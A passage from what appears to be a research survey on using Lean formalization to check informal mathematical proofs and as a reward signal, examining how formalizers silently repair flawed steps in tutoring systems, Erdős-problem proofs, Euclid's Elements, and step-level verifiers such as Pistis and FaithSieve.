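However, sensitivity to a hint doesn't show that a model understood it. When the Goedel provers answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five options. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 75% of the time. The hints may have hurt the Goedel provers because unfamiliar text disrupted their usual way of writing Lean, regardless of what the hints said.

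Every hint in the experiment was correct. Hints that named the wrong theorem would test whether the content matters. If wrong hints helped as much as correct ones, the model would be responding to the presence of a hint rather than to its mathematics. Comparing sound and flawed whole proofs in the same way would come close to measuring the gap in pass rates that a reward depends on.

Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 as an agent that could search Lean's library and inspect files, and it proved 21 theorems that it had failed to prove without those tools. Such an agent may abandon a failed proof and look for a library theorem that applies, or formalize the argument differently. Most of the successful proofs were short and direct, and only seven contained a chain of three or more intermediate results. If a formalizer worked this way, its Lean proof would include few of the steps in a long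 informal argument, so a wrong step in the middle would usually have no counterpart for Lean to reject.

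## Repairs observed in teaching and in research mathematics

Gui and colleagues planted one error per proof by a fixed rule. Several other projects, none of which used Lean's verdict as a reward, have recorded what a formalizer did with real errors by students and research mathematicians. The teaching projects measured translations and verdicts, while the research projects mostly describe a few finished formalizations.

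A tutoring system that corrects a student's step and marks it as verified hides the mistake from the person who made it.

### Proofs with a missing step

*LeanTutor* describes a tutoring system and tests it on 146 incorrect proofs about the natural numbers. The researchers made each one by deleting a step near the end of a correct proof, which imitates a student who jumps to a conclusion.

One of these proofs shows that a + b = b + a by induction on b. In the inductive step, the proof may assume a + d = d + a and must establish the same equation for d + 1, written `succ d`. It rewrites both sides and declares them equal without using the assumption:

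```
-- goal: a + succ d = succ d + a
rw [succ_add]   -- a + succ d = succ (d + a)
rw [add_succ]   -- succ (a + d) = succ (d + a)
rfl             -- error: the two sides are not the same
```

The missing line is `rw [hd]`, which applies the assumption. If a formalizer inserts it before the last line, Lean accepts the proof.

The system uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to translate one sentence at a time into one tactic. Lean checks the file after each tactic. If Lean reports any error other than an unfinished proof, the system marks the sentence as wrong and stops.

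To pass the test on an incorrect proof, the system must correctly translate every step before the mistake, and its translation of the mistaken step must cause a Lean error. A formalizer that inserted `rw [hd]` would therefore fail.

| Method | Success on 150 correct proofs | Success on 146 incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Step by step, with a reference solution | 18.0% | 30.1% |
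| Whole proof at once | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Whole proof at once, with a reference solution | 26.7% | 21.9% |

With a reference solution in the prompt, step-by-step translation succeeded on 44 incorrect proofs and whole-proof translation on 32. On correct proofs, whole-proof translation did better. One would expect this pattern if a model that sees the entire proof is more likely to make it work, but the evidence is weak because the difference on incorrect proofs is only 12 and the 95% intervals overlap.

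The number of failures also doesn't show how often the system repaired a proof, because the test doesn't distinguish a filled gap from a mistranslated earlier step. Mistranslation was probably more common, since the system failed on most of the correct proofs too. Some successes may be accidental, because any Lean error in the right place counts, even one caused by bad syntax. The researchers also acknowledge that deleting steps automatically can produce unrealistic errors.

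Adding the reference solution roughly doubled success on incorrect proofs in the step-by-step method, presumably because the formalizer got more of the earlier steps right. This was surprising because the reference contains the correct argument and so could have encouraged repairs. When the formalizer mistranslated a step, it copied a tactic from the reference 51% of the time. A stronger formalizer would need less help with the earlier steps, but the reference would still contain the argument that fills the gap.

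### Mistakes in a linear algebra course

Guo and colleagues, an overlapping team at Berkeley, tested LeanSide on proofs that students wrote during an undergraduate course. The students submitted 137 proofs in 23 sessions. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one incorrect step, and 24 were incomplete but had no incorrect steps. Experts who knew the course compared each step with its Lean translation.

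They judged 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (19%). The compiler feedback loop caused 12 of the unfaithful translations by correcting small mistakes. In others, the formalizer turned vague steps into stronger claims than the student had made.

The loop corrected only certain mistakes because of how LeanSide divides the work. One component turns each step into a Lean statement ending in `sorry`, and retries until Lean accepts the statement as well formed. A separate prover then tries to prove it. Two hypothetical steps show the difference:

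```
example (k : ℤ) : (2*k + 1)^2 - 1 = 4*k^2 + 2*k := by sorry
example (x : Matrix (Fin 3) (Fin 1) ℝ) : 0 ≤ (x * x).trace := by sorry
```

The first statement is false, but Lean accepts it because of the `sorry`. The prover then fails to prove it, so the student learns that the step is wrong. Lean rejects the second statement immediately because it multiplies one column of three numbers by another, which matrix multiplication does not allow. A student who wrote this probably meant xᵀx, and adding the transpose is an easy way to make the statement compile. The loop therefore tends to correct mistakes that cannot be expressed in Lean, but it passes ordinary false claims to the prover unchanged.

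LeanSide doesn't assemble a proof if any step has failed, so a flawed proof can pass only if every wrong step in it goes undetected. Guo and colleagues describe the rate at which incorrect and incomplete proofs passed as very low. Their step counts imply that at most 23 of the 57 proofs with errors passed. LeanSide translated 95 of the incorrect steps faithfully and accepted only one of them, which it had misclassified as a restatement of a known fact and so never checked. It translated another 22 unfaithfully, so at most 23 wrong steps could have gone undetected. The number of proofs that passed is probably much lower, since the proofs with errors contained about two wrong steps each on average.

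If a trainer had used these verdicts as rewards, failing to reward correct proofs might have been the larger problem. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so only 73% would have earned the reward.

LeanSide preserved errors far better than most of the formalizers that Gui and colleagues tested with planted errors. An important reason is probably that LeanSide finalizes the statement of each step before it starts proving, so the prover cannot replace a false claim with a true one. Its prompt also asks the formalizer to preserve errors, which Gui and colleagues' prompt did not.

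The errors also differed, since a student's misconception can leave fewer clues to the right answer than a single changed number. The rates have different denominators too, because Gui and colleagues excluded unclear outputs, while the classroom experts judged nearly every step. The classroom study had no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

### What students noticed

LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into English and displays the translation beside the student's step. The translator receives only the Lean code and any error message, not the student's proof, so if the formalization corrected a step, the translation describes the corrected version and the student can see how it differs from the original.

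In 11 of the 87 revisions that Guo and colleagues analysed, students found a mistake because the verified claim differed from what they had written. In three other cases, they missed an unfaithful translation, and each time the next revision was unproductive. Students usually looked first at steps with error messages and paid less attention to those with a green mark. When asked, they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. A reward pipeline that returns only a pass or failure would give the policy the equivalent of the green mark without the translated claim.

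The experts' count covers whether LeanSide stated each claim faithfully, but the prover can still prove a faithful claim by a different argument from the student's. Two students found examples by reading comments in the Lean code. One student's step had passed only because both sides of an equation reduced to zero, which was not the student's reason. The prover had proved another student's step circularly, using the theorem's final conclusion. Such cases are hard to notice, since 20 of the 23 students said the code gave them no additional information they needed.

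Some students wrote the conclusion as their final step without a complete argument for it. On simpler problems, the prover could justify that step on its own. LeanSide then displayed a large-jump warning that described the missing reasoning, and students used it as a hint for their next attempt. The prover had filled a gap, but not silently, because the warning showed students what was missing. If the system had reported only that Lean accepted the step, a student could have mistaken the bare conclusion for an adequate proof.

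In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues examined how such jumps affect grades. They ran a similar pipeline on 50 student answers to one problem, all previously graded by people on a seven-item rubric. When the system gave credit for every claim a student made, it agreed with the human grades 57.1% of the time. When it withheld credit from steps whose Lean proofs covered two or more rubric items, agreement rose to 62.1%, because it gave undeserved credit less often. The gain is modest, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on grades is an indirect measure of whether a system detects jumps.

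They also measured how much the formalizer added to 100 student proofs. A language model found a matching student step for 79% of the Lean lemmas, but for only 41% of the smaller claims inside them and 10% of the intermediate proof states. Even a faithful formalization normally leaves most of this finest level of detail unmatched.

The formalizer also left out some steps. Only 72% of the students' steps had a matching lemma, though some of the rest were probably definitions, which LeanSide is designed to put in the setup instead of stating as lemmas. But if a formalizer omits a wrong claim, Lean can't reject it.

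### A repair found after Lean had accepted the proof

Mathematicians working on open problems have less reason to object when a formalizer improves their argument. The clearest example comes from problem 650 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, describe how two AI systems helped solve it.

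The problem starts with m positive integers and an open interval twice as long as the largest of them. The goal is to find how many of the integers can always be paired with different multiples of themselves inside the interval. The answer is the smaller of m and 2√m, rounded up. For 100 integers, 20 such pairs always exist, and some choices of integers and interval allow no more than 20.

GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the first draft of the proof. Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from the company Harmonic, turned it into Lean. Part of the proof cuts the interval in half and assigns each integer a pair of its multiples, one from each half. If different integers always get different pairs, then a set S of integers satisfies

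|S| ≤ L × R ≤ ((L + R)/2)²,

where L and R are the numbers of available multiples in the two halves. So the set has at least 2√|S| multiples available in total, which leads to the lower bound.

In the usual case, the proof pairs an integer's last multiple in the left half with its first in the right half. These multiples differ by the integer itself, so no two integers can share a pair. The argument must change when the interval's midpoint is a multiple of the largest integer. The proof then reserves the midpoint for that integer, and any other integer that divides the midpoint needs a different pair.

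The counting argument fails for the integers 3, 6 and 9 and the interval from 0 to 18, whose midpoint is 9, because two of the integers get the same pair. The integer 6 gets the pair (6, 12). The integer 3 cannot use 9, and moving one multiple in each direction from the midpoint also gives (6, 12).

Van Doorn and colleagues report that the draft's rule for this case also gave some different integers the same pair. Aristotle replaced it with a working rule that divides the integers into three types, one of which moves two multiples in each direction. In the example, 3 then gets (3, 15). Proving that integers of different types never share a pair takes a further argument.

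They discovered the flaw only after the formalization was complete, and were confused that Lean had accepted a proof they now knew was wrong in its original form. They had to translate the Lean back into ordinary mathematics to find out what Aristotle had changed. The published paper uses Aristotle's rule and attributes it to Aristotle.

The repair was a substantial step correction. The draft had the right overall strategy, but its rule was false and the replacement needed its own proof. If a trainer had rewarded GPT-5.4 Pro for that draft based on Lean's verdict, the reward would have been a false positive under any standard that requires correct key steps. A very lenient grader might still have considered the strategy the main achievement.

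### Erdős problem 728 and the missing denominator

An earlier case, from January 2026, is better known, but less detail is available about the repair. Problem 728 is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, a = 4, b = 3 and n = 6 satisfy the condition, since 4! × 3! = 144 divides 6! × 1! = 720.

GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal proof, and Aristotle translated it into Lean. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the proof had some minor errors that Aristotle fixed automatically. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the Erdős problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt.

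In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof for human readers. The proof shows that, for any chosen constant C, infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy the problem's condition with a + b − n about C log n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which reduces the condition to whether one binomial coefficient divides another. It then counts the carries when m is added to itself in base p, for each prime p, and finds an m that produces enough carries for every prime at once.

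This explanation starts from the finished Lean proof, so it presents the repaired argument. After the first proofs, another participant ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean, and Sothanaphan then translated the result into prose. The translation isn't exact, because the Lean file uses a lemma that the prose proof bypasses. A reader who has only the final text cannot tell which steps GPT-5.2 Pro got wrong.

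The community around the problem collection did examine the theorem statement closely. The problem has easy solutions if a and b can be very large, so they had to work out what Erdős probably meant. Mathematicians have a strong reason to look for changes to a statement, because these affect what a result means. They have less reason to compare a draft with an accepted Lean proof if they only care whether the theorem is true.

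Neither Erdős case gives a repair rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that people rarely publish failures while successes spread quickly. The article also describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which puts the success rate at one to two percent, but that is a rate of solved problems. Calculating a repair rate would require a collection of flawed drafts and a count of those that the formalizer turned into accepted proofs.

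Published cases leave out flawed drafts that the formalizer couldn't repair, which makes repair seem easier than it is. They also leave out repairs that nobody noticed, and so understate how often repair happens. Van Doorn and colleagues might never have reported theirs if they had not gone back to the draft. Because of these omissions, even a long list of cases wouldn't show how common repairs are.

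Open problems are also a poor guide to training problems. A formalizer can repair a proof only if it can find a valid replacement for the faulty part, which may be very hard when nobody has solved the problem. Training sets contain many theorems with short, known proofs, and a capable formalizer is much more likely to be able to repair a flawed proof of one of these.

### Asking the author before changing a result

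*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system designed to report its repairs. The system checks a mathematician's own paper for errors and produces a corrected version with Lean proofs. A language model first reviews each statement and proof in ordinary language. If it finds an error, another model proposes a small repair and a separate reviewer checks it.

The system asks the author before making a repair that would substantively change a main result. The author can accept the repair, reject it, request a different one, or explain that the reviewer misread the paper. The system applies other repairs itself, but shows the original text in red and the new text in blue. A fully automatic mode makes all the decisions itself, then lists them for the author to approve or reject.

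The researchers tried the system on three of their own papers. In one, about estimating a treatment's effect under extreme conditions, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. One of the five was a formula for the effect. Its proof assumed that treatment was unrelated to people's potential outcomes given both the observed and unobserved conditions, but the paper had stated this assumption only for the observed conditions.

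The reviewing model constructed a case that met the paper's assumptions, but the formula gave 3/2 when the true effect was 3/4. The researchers kept the formula and added the missing assumption, along with several others that the proof needed. Lean then accepted proofs of all seven revised results.

In one of the other two papers, Lean accepted all twelve results as printed. In the second, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and the system refuted two, finding no repair that would preserve their claims. The sample is small and comes from the system's developers, so it is weak evidence of how often published papers contain errors.

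In these cases, the errors often made the theorem itself false, so a repair had to change the statement. *PaperFormalizer* compares every Lean statement with the paper, which can reveal such a change. In a reward pipeline for known theorems, a repair changes only the argument, so comparing statements does not reveal it.

The system can also catch flawed proofs of true theorems, but it relies on the language model's review for this. When the system later fills in the Lean proofs, it checks that the statements are faithful and that the proofs contain no placeholders or unusual axioms. These checks would not reveal a bad argument that the reviewer missed and the prover replaced, so the red and blue markings would not show it either.

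### How much a formalizer can now supply

In 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its model Claude wrote the Lean version in 11 days. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in a paper of 129 pages.

The finished proof contains 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Much of this length comes from background results that the written proof relies on but nobody had formalized. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, and humans guided the mathematics only with occasional instructions about which part to do next.

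Claude followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument rather than discovering a proof from scratch, and it used a platform that tracked which theorems it still had to prove. Earlier attempts without that platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful run produced about six billion tokens, far too many for checking each proof in a training run. Anthropic does not report how often Claude had to correct or complete the written proof, so we cannot use this case to estimate how often repairs occur.

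It does show how much missing detail a formalizer can supply when it has enough time and a sound source. The proofs in a typical training set need a tiny fraction of that work. A solution to an undergraduate exercise can omit its main idea and still leave a much smaller gap than the one Claude filled here.

Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, partly with Richard Taylor. If a formalizer that knew the proof published in 1995 added the missing argument to the 1993 version and produced a file that Lean accepted, the file would prove the theorem. But rewarding the 1993 version on that basis would credit it with an argument that took another year to find.

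## Checking a proof step by step so that repairs show

A formalizer that writes a whole Lean file at once produces the claims and their proofs in the same pass. If a claim in the informal proof is false, the formalizer can change it or leave it out. Some systems, including LeanSide in part, prevent this by writing every claim in Lean before any attempt to prove it, so the proof of a false claim has to fail.

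StepProof, ProofFlow and Pistis produce translations, while FaithSieve and a study of logic puzzles produce verdicts. None of the systems described here computes a reward.

### One sentence at a time

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence of a proof as a small theorem. A language model translates one sentence into Isabelle, and Isabelle checks it before the model translates the next. If a sentence fails, the user can revise it without losing the steps already verified.

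The method was tested only on correct solutions to GSM8K word problems, so the results don't show how well it catches errors. When an 8-billion-parameter model translated the solutions step by step, Isabelle accepted 6.1% of them in one attempt, compared with 5.3% when the model translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten retries for each failed step, 27.9% passed. A retry lets the model reword a claim that failed, and *ProofFlow* points out that the evaluation measured only whether the code was accepted, not whether it kept the original meaning.

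Many sentences in a proof are not small theorems. One solution included "Make sure you see why this is the case", which contains no claim. Another used the inverse of 7 modulo 50 before showing that the inverse exists. Hu and colleagues edited 100 number theory solutions by hand to remove such problems, and the share that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%. If a language model did this editing, it could repair the proof at that stage too.

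In StepProof, each sentence can use everything before it. *ProofFlow* restricts this with a dependency graph. A language model reads the informal proof and records which earlier facts each step uses. A formalizer then turns each step into a separate Lean lemma that can use only those facts, and a prover tries to prove it. If the prover fails, it tries to prove the opposite. If it proves the opposite, the informal step was wrong or badly stated.

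The graph prevented the shortcut from L1 to L3 described earlier, which came from a proof that 8 divides n² − 1 when n is odd.

In its best configuration, the pipeline completed 53.3% of 1,737 steps and labeled another 2.2% as failures caused by the informal proof. One step in that 2.2% contained the equation 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = (a² − b²)(a − b), whose left side is three times its right side. Another only omitted the condition that a complex number is nonzero.

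The language model that builds the graph also rewrites each step as a self-contained statement, so it can correct an error before the formalizer receives the step. This may partly explain why ProofFlow repaired so many of the planted errors in Gui and colleagues' tests.

### Fixing the claims before the search

Mao and colleagues specify more exactly what a translation must preserve. Their system, Pistis, starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and an informal proof of it, divides the proof into short pieces, and imposes five conditions.

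| Condition | What it requires | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces, joined in order, reproduce the whole informal proof | A script |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes one assertion and lists its assumptions separately | A human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each assertion and assumption has the same meaning as the words | A human expert |
| Order | The assertions appear in Lean in their original order | A script |
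| Citation | Any result that a piece cites appears in the Lean proof before that piece's assertion | A script |

Lean separately checks that the finished proof is valid and contains no `sorry`.

The first stage, called mapping, produces a Lean file that contains the claims but not their proofs. Euclid's proof about triangles with two equal angles begins "For if AB is unequal to AC then one of them is greater." Pistis records "AB is unequal to AC" as an assumption and "one of them is greater" as the assertion. The assertion becomes:

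```
have step1 : |(a-b)| > |(a-c)| ∨ |(a-c)| > |(a-b)| := by sorry
```

Euclid then writes "Let AB be greater" and never returns to the other case. The mapping makes this an explicit "without loss of generality" step, so the prover must later show that the two cases are symmetric. The flawed proof of a² + 2b² ≥ 2ab discussed earlier would fail here, because swapping a and b gives a different inequality.

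Near the end of the proof, Euclid shows that a triangle equals a smaller one inside it and calls this absurd. The mapping records his remark as the claim `False`, which Lean accepts only if the preceding facts contradict each other. The finished proof adds that the large triangle's area is the sum of the areas of its two parts and that the part Euclid cut off has a positive area, so the remaining part cannot equal the whole. This is elaboration, since Euclid cites the principle that the whole is greater than the part.

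The expert sends back any claim that doesn't match the text. After approval, a script locks the mapping so the proof-search agent can't change it.

### A search that cannot change the claims

The second stage replaces each `sorry` with a proof. Its search procedure, OrderDecompose, takes the claims in order.

1. The agent chooses facts that are available at that point in the proof, and an automatic solver has 30 seconds to derive the claim from them.
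2. If the solver fails, the agent proposes smaller lemmas. The system keeps them only if they are enough to prove the claim and if the proof can supply everything they assume.
3. The system proves each lemma in the same way, splitting it further if necessary.
4. When the claim has a complete proof, the agent moves to the next one.

The agent can't alter, reorder or skip the mapped claims, but it can insert lines between them. Software enforces these rules. For example, the agent can run Lean only through a script that performs the checks, and it can't write the proof of a later step until the current one passes.

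If the agent can't prove a claim, it can try to refute it by proving the negation from the theorem's hypotheses, or by constructing a figure that satisfies the hypotheses but violates the claim. Either result shows that the informal proof contains a false claim. A failed search for a proof is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have missed a proof that exists.

To test Pistis's search procedure, Mao and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same mapped files without Pistis's tools and instructions. They ran each of 15 propositions three times. Pistis finished all 45 runs, while the model without the tools proved only 6 of the 15 propositions and usually reached the 12-hour limit. The cost per successful proof was $15.60 with Pistis and $28.80 without it.

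Even the lower figure is high for reinforcement learning. If a policy wrote eight proofs for each of 1,000 problems, checking every proof once at $15.60 would cost about $125,000, not counting the experts' time.

### Gaps and mistakes in Euclid

Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to 92 propositions from the first three books of the *Elements*. They marked 33 unproved assumptions, 17 other gaps and 2 citation mistakes.

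The assumptions come from phrases such as "since P and Q, therefore R", in which the writer treats P and Q as already known. Before the main search, a script tries to prove each assumption with a short list of automatic tactics. If none works, the script marks a gap and leaves the assumption for the agent to prove. The script failed to prove 33 of the 311 assumptions it tested.

The first proposition of Book III cuts a line in half, but the English edition mistakenly cites Proposition I.9, which cuts an angle in half, instead of I.10. The mistake is in the edition, not Euclid's argument, and a prover free to choose its own lemmas could have used I.10 without anyone noticing the mistake.

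Proposition III.35, about two lines that cross inside a circle, has a more serious gap. Euclid proves the case where both lines pass through the centre and the case where neither does, but he omits the case where only one does. The finished Lean proof includes the missing case, with a comment that marks the gap.

Pistis therefore still fills gaps, but it records them. A reward pipeline would have to use those records. If it gave a reward of 1 to any file that Lean accepted, Euclid's proof would get full credit for a case he never considered.

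Mao and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness is unattainable, because a translation that mirrored the text exactly would omit the same steps and Lean would reject it. They describe their five conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and accept that deciding which omissions count as gaps is subjective.

They also rely on human experts for the mapping, the step where a silent repair is easiest. If the mapping replaces a wrong claim with a right one, the later safeguards protect the corrected text, not the original. A language model can do the mapping instead, but they warn that quality may fall.

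Fourteen researchers and students who knew Lean compared Pistis's formalization of Book I with an earlier one. They rated how well each followed Euclid's steps on a scale from 0 to 5, giving Pistis an average of 4.52 and the earlier version 3.68. These ratings are for translations of a famous and mostly sound text. The study gives examples of flawed proofs that Pistis refuted, but doesn't report how often it catches them.

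### Checking small steps and weighing Lean's evidence

*FaithSieve* uses Lean to find the first wrong step in an informal proof. It is designed to address the problem noted earlier, that a strong prover can pass over a local error. Suppose a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c. If a prover shows that a implies c, it has confirmed the conclusion but neither inference.

The system therefore divides a proof as finely as it can.

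1. A language model splits each written step into smaller ones. For each of these, it records the known facts and the current goal before and after. Its instructions forbid it to correct errors or drop words such as "only" and "unique".
2. The model rates how suspicious each small step is. The system selects the earliest suspicious one, together with up to six steps before it.
3. It turns each selected step into one or more obligations, which are statements that must hold if the step is valid. For a division into cases, one obligation might be that the cases cover every possibility.
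4. A formalizer writes the obligation in Lean, and a language model scores how faithful the Lean statement is. If the score is too low, the formalizer tries again.
5. Once the statement passes, the prover may change only the proof. It tries to prove obligations that seem correct and to refute those that seem wrong. If it fails within ten minutes, the result counts as inconclusive.
6. The system combines all the evidence and reports the first wrong step, or reports that the proof is correct.

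In one example, a proof had reached 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a cannot be 4/3, so the step failed. (The equations give a = 8/5. The paper's own commentary gives 4/5, a slip that the Lean proof does not detect because it only rules out 4/3.)

The faithfulness score decides whether Lean's result counts as evidence:

score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall.

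Each part lies between 0 and 1. The first two measure how well the Lean statement preserves the obligation's premises and conclusion. The third averages five judgements, including whether the objects and the direction of the implication are the same. Suppose the Lean version drops one of an obligation's two premises. With a premise score of 0.5, a conclusion score of 1 and an overall score of 0.9, the result is about 0.64. Some parts also have their own minimum, so a statement that reverses an implication should fail even if its other scores are high.

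Two experts audited 135 Lean statements to test this gate. It accepted 105 of the 115 they considered faithful, but also 13 of the 20 they considered unfaithful. Those 13 included trivial statements and statements with extra assumptions or weaker conclusions. The premise score averages over the original's premises, so an extra premise in Lean doesn't lower it unless the language model detects the change and gives something else a lower score.

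Errors can also disappear in the first stage. In a separate audit of 50 proofs, the finer version preserved the first error in only 43. In some of the other seven, it may have silently repaired the error before Lean was involved.

### Results, ablations and costs

The main test used proofs by GPT-4o, an older language model, in which mathematics PhD students had marked the first error. *FaithSieve* compares the full system, which uses GPT-5.4, with direct judging, in which the same model reads the proof and names the first wrong step. An answer counts as exact only if it identifies the step the students marked or correctly reports that there is no error.

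| Problems | Method | Exact accuracy | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 olympiad | Direct judging | 72.29% | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| 350 olympiad | FaithSieve | 81.43% | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| 200 university | Direct judging | 75.0% | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 |
| 200 university | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve substantially improved exact accuracy over direct judging because it was better at accepting valid proofs and at locating errors. It was no better at recognizing invalid proofs, accepting as many of them as direct judging did on the olympiad problems and two more on the university problems.

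If these verdicts were used as rewards, the pass rate for valid proofs (t in the earlier model) on the olympiad problems would rise from 78% to 91%, while the pass rate for invalid proofs (s) would stay at 4%. That would be a better training signal, even with the same number of false-positive rewards.

The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, reveal more about repair. On the olympiad problems, exact accuracy was 73.43% without Lean or the arithmetic checker. Keeping the formal checks but relaxing the faithfulness gate lowered it to 70.86%, and applying the checks to the original coarse steps lowered it to 60.86%. Both figures are below the 72.29% for direct judging. Formal checks of the wrong statement, or of too large a step, therefore gave lower accuracy than no formal checks. These tests reused stored results from earlier stages, so a complete rerun might give somewhat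 different figures.

In a test of token use, the full system used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as direct judging. Using that many tokens to repeat the direct judging does not seem to be a good substitute. On 200 reasoning problems from another benchmark, a smaller model reached 61.0% with FaithSieve. A majority vote over 241 direct judgements, which used roughly the same number of tokens, reached 51.0%.

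### When the claim is true but the reason is wrong

The flawed proof about odd squares states that n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) is divisible by 4 and by 2, "so it is divisible by 8". It is a hard test for these methods because every claim in the proof is true and only the inference is wrong.

Pistis handles only Euclidean geometry, but a mapping in its style would look like this:

```
have step1 : n^2 - 1 = 4*k*(k + 1) := by sorry
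have step2 : 4 ∣ n^2 - 1 ∧ 2 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by sorry
have step3 : 8 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by sorry
```

A prover can complete all three. For the last, it can use `step1` and the fact that k(k + 1) is even, which the policy never mentioned. The mapping satisfies all five conditions, and there is no false claim to refute. The separate test of assumptions also passes, because n² − 1 is divisible by 4 and by 2, but that test shows only that the stated reasons are true, not that they are sufficient.

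*FaithSieve* has a similar weakness. Its obligation for the last step would be that 8 divides n² − 1 given everything known so far, including n = 2k + 1. This is true, so Lean's evidence would support the flawed step. The faithfulness score might even penalize a Lean statement that left out n = 2k + 1, because that equation is part of the context. FaithSieve has a type of obligation that checks whether a justification supports its claim, but its published rules generate it only when a proof divides into cases. The language model that reviews each step in prose could still detect the mistake.

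A dependency graph like the one in *ProofFlow* comes closer, because the last lemma can use only the two facts that the proof cites:

```
example (n : ℤ) (h4 : 4 ∣ n^2 - 1) (h2 : 2 ∣ n^2 - 1) :
    8 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by sorry
```

This is also true, because if 2 divides n² − 1, then n must be odd and the original theorem applies. A strong prover could recover the missing argument from the form of the expression, even without the hypothesis that n is odd.

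The error appears only when an arbitrary integer m replaces n² − 1. Lean can then refute the inference with m = 4:

```
example : ¬ ∀ m : ℤ, 4 ∣ m → 2 ∣ m → 8 ∣ m :=
  fun h => absurd (h 4 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)) (by norm_num)
```

Checking a reason therefore means isolating the inference from other facts that would make its conclusion true, and deciding how much to remove takes judgement. Suppose the policy had correctly written that 4k(k + 1) is divisible by 8 because k(k + 1) is even. Replacing the whole expression with m would lose the link between reason and conclusion, and a valid step would fail. Replacing only k(k + 1) with j gives the right general statement, that 8 divides 4j whenever j is even. A language model that chooses how far to generalize can still repair a bad inference by keeping too much of the context.

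*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) gives some evidence of the drawbacks of strictly checking reasons. It studied logic puzzles in which the task is to decide from given premises whether a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain. A language model wrote a chain of small derivations and cited the support for each one. The system then translated each derivation into first-order logic and used a theorem prover, Prover9, to try to derive it from the cited support alone.

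The prover accepted 93% of the derivations. It rejected only 2.8% of those that applied a single "if P, then Q" rule, but 21.5% of those that combined several inferences and 28.7% of those that reworded a claim. Many of these rejections would seem pedantic to a human. In one puzzle, the model applied a rule about restaurants to Subway, and the prover rejected the step because no premise stated that Subway was a restaurant. About a quarter of the rejected derivations that combined several inferences used a premise or earlier result that the model had not cited.

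A reward that checked reasons this strictly would deny credit to some sound proofs. It would also encourage the policy to state its reasons more fully, which a trainer might welcome.

### When a false step becomes an assumption

Checking steps separately also creates the opposite problem. To test the fifth step of a proof, a system may assume that the first four are correct. If one of those is false, the system can sometimes prove the fifth even though it is also false. StepProof has a HOLD option that lets a user provisionally accept an unverified sentence and continue, and `sorry` does the same in a Lean file.

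Take the policy that expanded (2k + 1)² − 1 as 4k² + 2k instead of 4k² + 4k. The two expressions are equal only when k = 0. If a system admits the wrong equation as an assumption, Lean will accept this proof that 16 divides n² − 1:

```
example (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2*k + 1)
    (bad : n^2 - 1 = 4*k^2 + 2*k) : 16 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by
  have hk : k = 0 := by rw [hn] at bad; linarith
  simp [hn, hk]
```

The conclusion is false for n = 3, since 3² − 1 = 8. But the wrong equation forces n to be 1, so n² − 1 is 0, which every integer divides. Any later claim that a particular number divides n² − 1 would also pass.

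The damage is greater when the assumptions contradict each other, because a contradiction implies every statement. Canoğlu and Qara measured this effect in their system, which tried to prove the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the translated premises and the accepted derivations whenever the language model answered "uncertain". They call this repair, although it changes a verdict rather than a proof. Of 378 changed verdicts, 52 were wrong, and in 41 of those the formal premises contradicted each other. All 41 became "true" because the prover always tried the hypothesis first.

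One puzzle had a rule about everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults". The intended rule covers people who do exactly one of the two, but the translated rule also covers people who do both. Michelle thinks outside the box, so the translated rule implied that she can express herself, while another premise was that she can't. From this contradiction, the prover derived that Michelle is creative. Under the intended rule, the premises imply that she is not.

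An accepted derivation can also introduce a contradiction. In another puzzle, the model wrote "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice" as a comment on its own progress. The translation turned the comment into the negation of a statement that is always true, and any conclusion follows from such a contradiction.

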